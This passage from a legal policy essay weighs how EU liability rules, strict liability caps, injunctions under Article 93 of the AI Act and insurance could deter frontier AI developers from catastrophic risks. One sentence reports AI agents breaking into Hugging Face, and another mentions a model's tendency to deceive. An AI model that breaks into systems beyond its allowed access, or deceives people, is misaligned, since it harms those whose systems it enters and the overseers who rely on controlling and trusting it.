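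The institute wanted to add this rule to the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn. The European Parliament had asked for something similar in October 2020, when it adopted a draft regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. But the draft capped compensation at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain economic losses. People harmed by the same operation of a system would have had to share these sums.

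Caps this low would have removed almost all of the incentive for a frontier developer. If the catastrophe counted as one operation, the developer would owe at most €3 million under the draft. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, its expected liability would be €300, compared with €2 million if victims could claim all its assets. European countries often let victims sue for the rest if they can prove fault, as Buiten and colleagues explain, but the draft's purpose was to spare victims from having to prove it.

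Andrea Bertolini's 2025 study for the European Parliament also recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, but it raises a serious objection to relying on it for deterrence. Bertolini found no evidence that product liability had led companies to invest more in safety, though safety legislation and fear of reputational damage did matter. He recommends strict liability because it would compensate victims quickly and predictably, with operators passing the cost on through insurance and prices.

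American studies of manufacturers and medical devices, reviewed by Galasso and Luo, suggest that liability does affect what companies develop, so Bertolini's finding may not hold for every kind of liability. European product liability produced few cases and fewer successful claims, and a rule that courts rarely enforce is a weak test of deterrence. Bertolini's proposal would still do little about a catastrophe, because it would make one operator liable, normally whoever controls the system and profits from using it. If a hospital runs an AI system that recruits patients for a clinical trial, the hospital might have to pay, even though the frontier developer knows much more about the model's tendency to deceive.

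Strict liability without punitive damages therefore leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved. It requires no official estimate of the risk, but only because it makes developers liable for harm that has already happened.

### Orders before anyone is hurt

A French association that learned of a missing safety evaluation could ask a court to order the test before the model harmed anyone. The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models throughout the EU. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an official evaluation has shown to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a provider's promises binding. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover.

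Such an order costs the developer money before any catastrophe occurs. For example, a two-month delay costs the developer €50 million if it would have earned that much by releasing its model two months earlier. The developer pays no one, so no claimant receives a windfall, and the order does not punish anybody. The order also responds to the dangerous conduct itself, as Koziol recommended.

Private claimants will find injunctions harder to obtain against a rare catastrophe than against an ordinary danger. A German court can forbid conduct that threatens someone's life, health or property without finding fault, but the claimant has to show that the threat to her is concrete. A 1 in 10,000 risk that she shares with everyone else on earth would probably not be enough.

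Courts also have to decide what to order. In 2021 a Dutch court told Shell to cut the carbon emissions connected with its business by 45 per cent by 2030. The appeal court in The Hague overturned the order in 2024. It accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found no sufficient basis for imposing a particular percentage on one company. The environmental group that sued took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. A judge asked to order a developer to make an AI model "safe enough" would face the same difficulty, with less scientific agreement to draw on. Ordering the developer to carry out an evaluation that the AI Act already requires would be much easier.

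The other weakness is delay. In early December 2026, almost five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. An order can prevent a catastrophe only if someone outside the company learns of the danger early enough, and a developer preparing a secret training run has no duty to warn potential claimants.

### Who has to put a number on the catastrophe?

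Weil's formula depends on *N*, the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, which one expert could reasonably put at €10 billion and another at €100 million. Trout's indemnity fee has the same weakness, because the developer would pay €10 billion if the survey produced the first expert's probabilities and €100 million if it produced the second's.

His estimate would rest on less information. A court in a near-miss case at least knows how the system failed, whereas the experts in the survey have to judge a model that nobody has trained yet. But the developer knows the fee before it goes ahead, and experts can correct a mistake in the next survey. By contrast, a developer that has paid a court's award for a risk that experts later reject will not get its money back.

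Compulsory insurance partly shares this weakness. With €200 billion of cover, the two experts would set the fair premium at €20 million and €200,000, the same hundredfold disagreement but over much smaller sums. An insurer that underestimates the risk may have to pay €200 billion, so it has more reason to investigate than a jury or a survey respondent does, though only for harm up to the cap.

The Commission and the courts can fine a developer or order a precaution without calculating *N*, but they cannot ignore the risk. The €100 million precaution is worth requiring only if the expected harm is above €200 million, and one expert's estimate is above that figure while the other's is below it. Legislators have to make this judgment when they decide which safety duties to impose. After that, the Commission only has to prove that the developer broke the rule.
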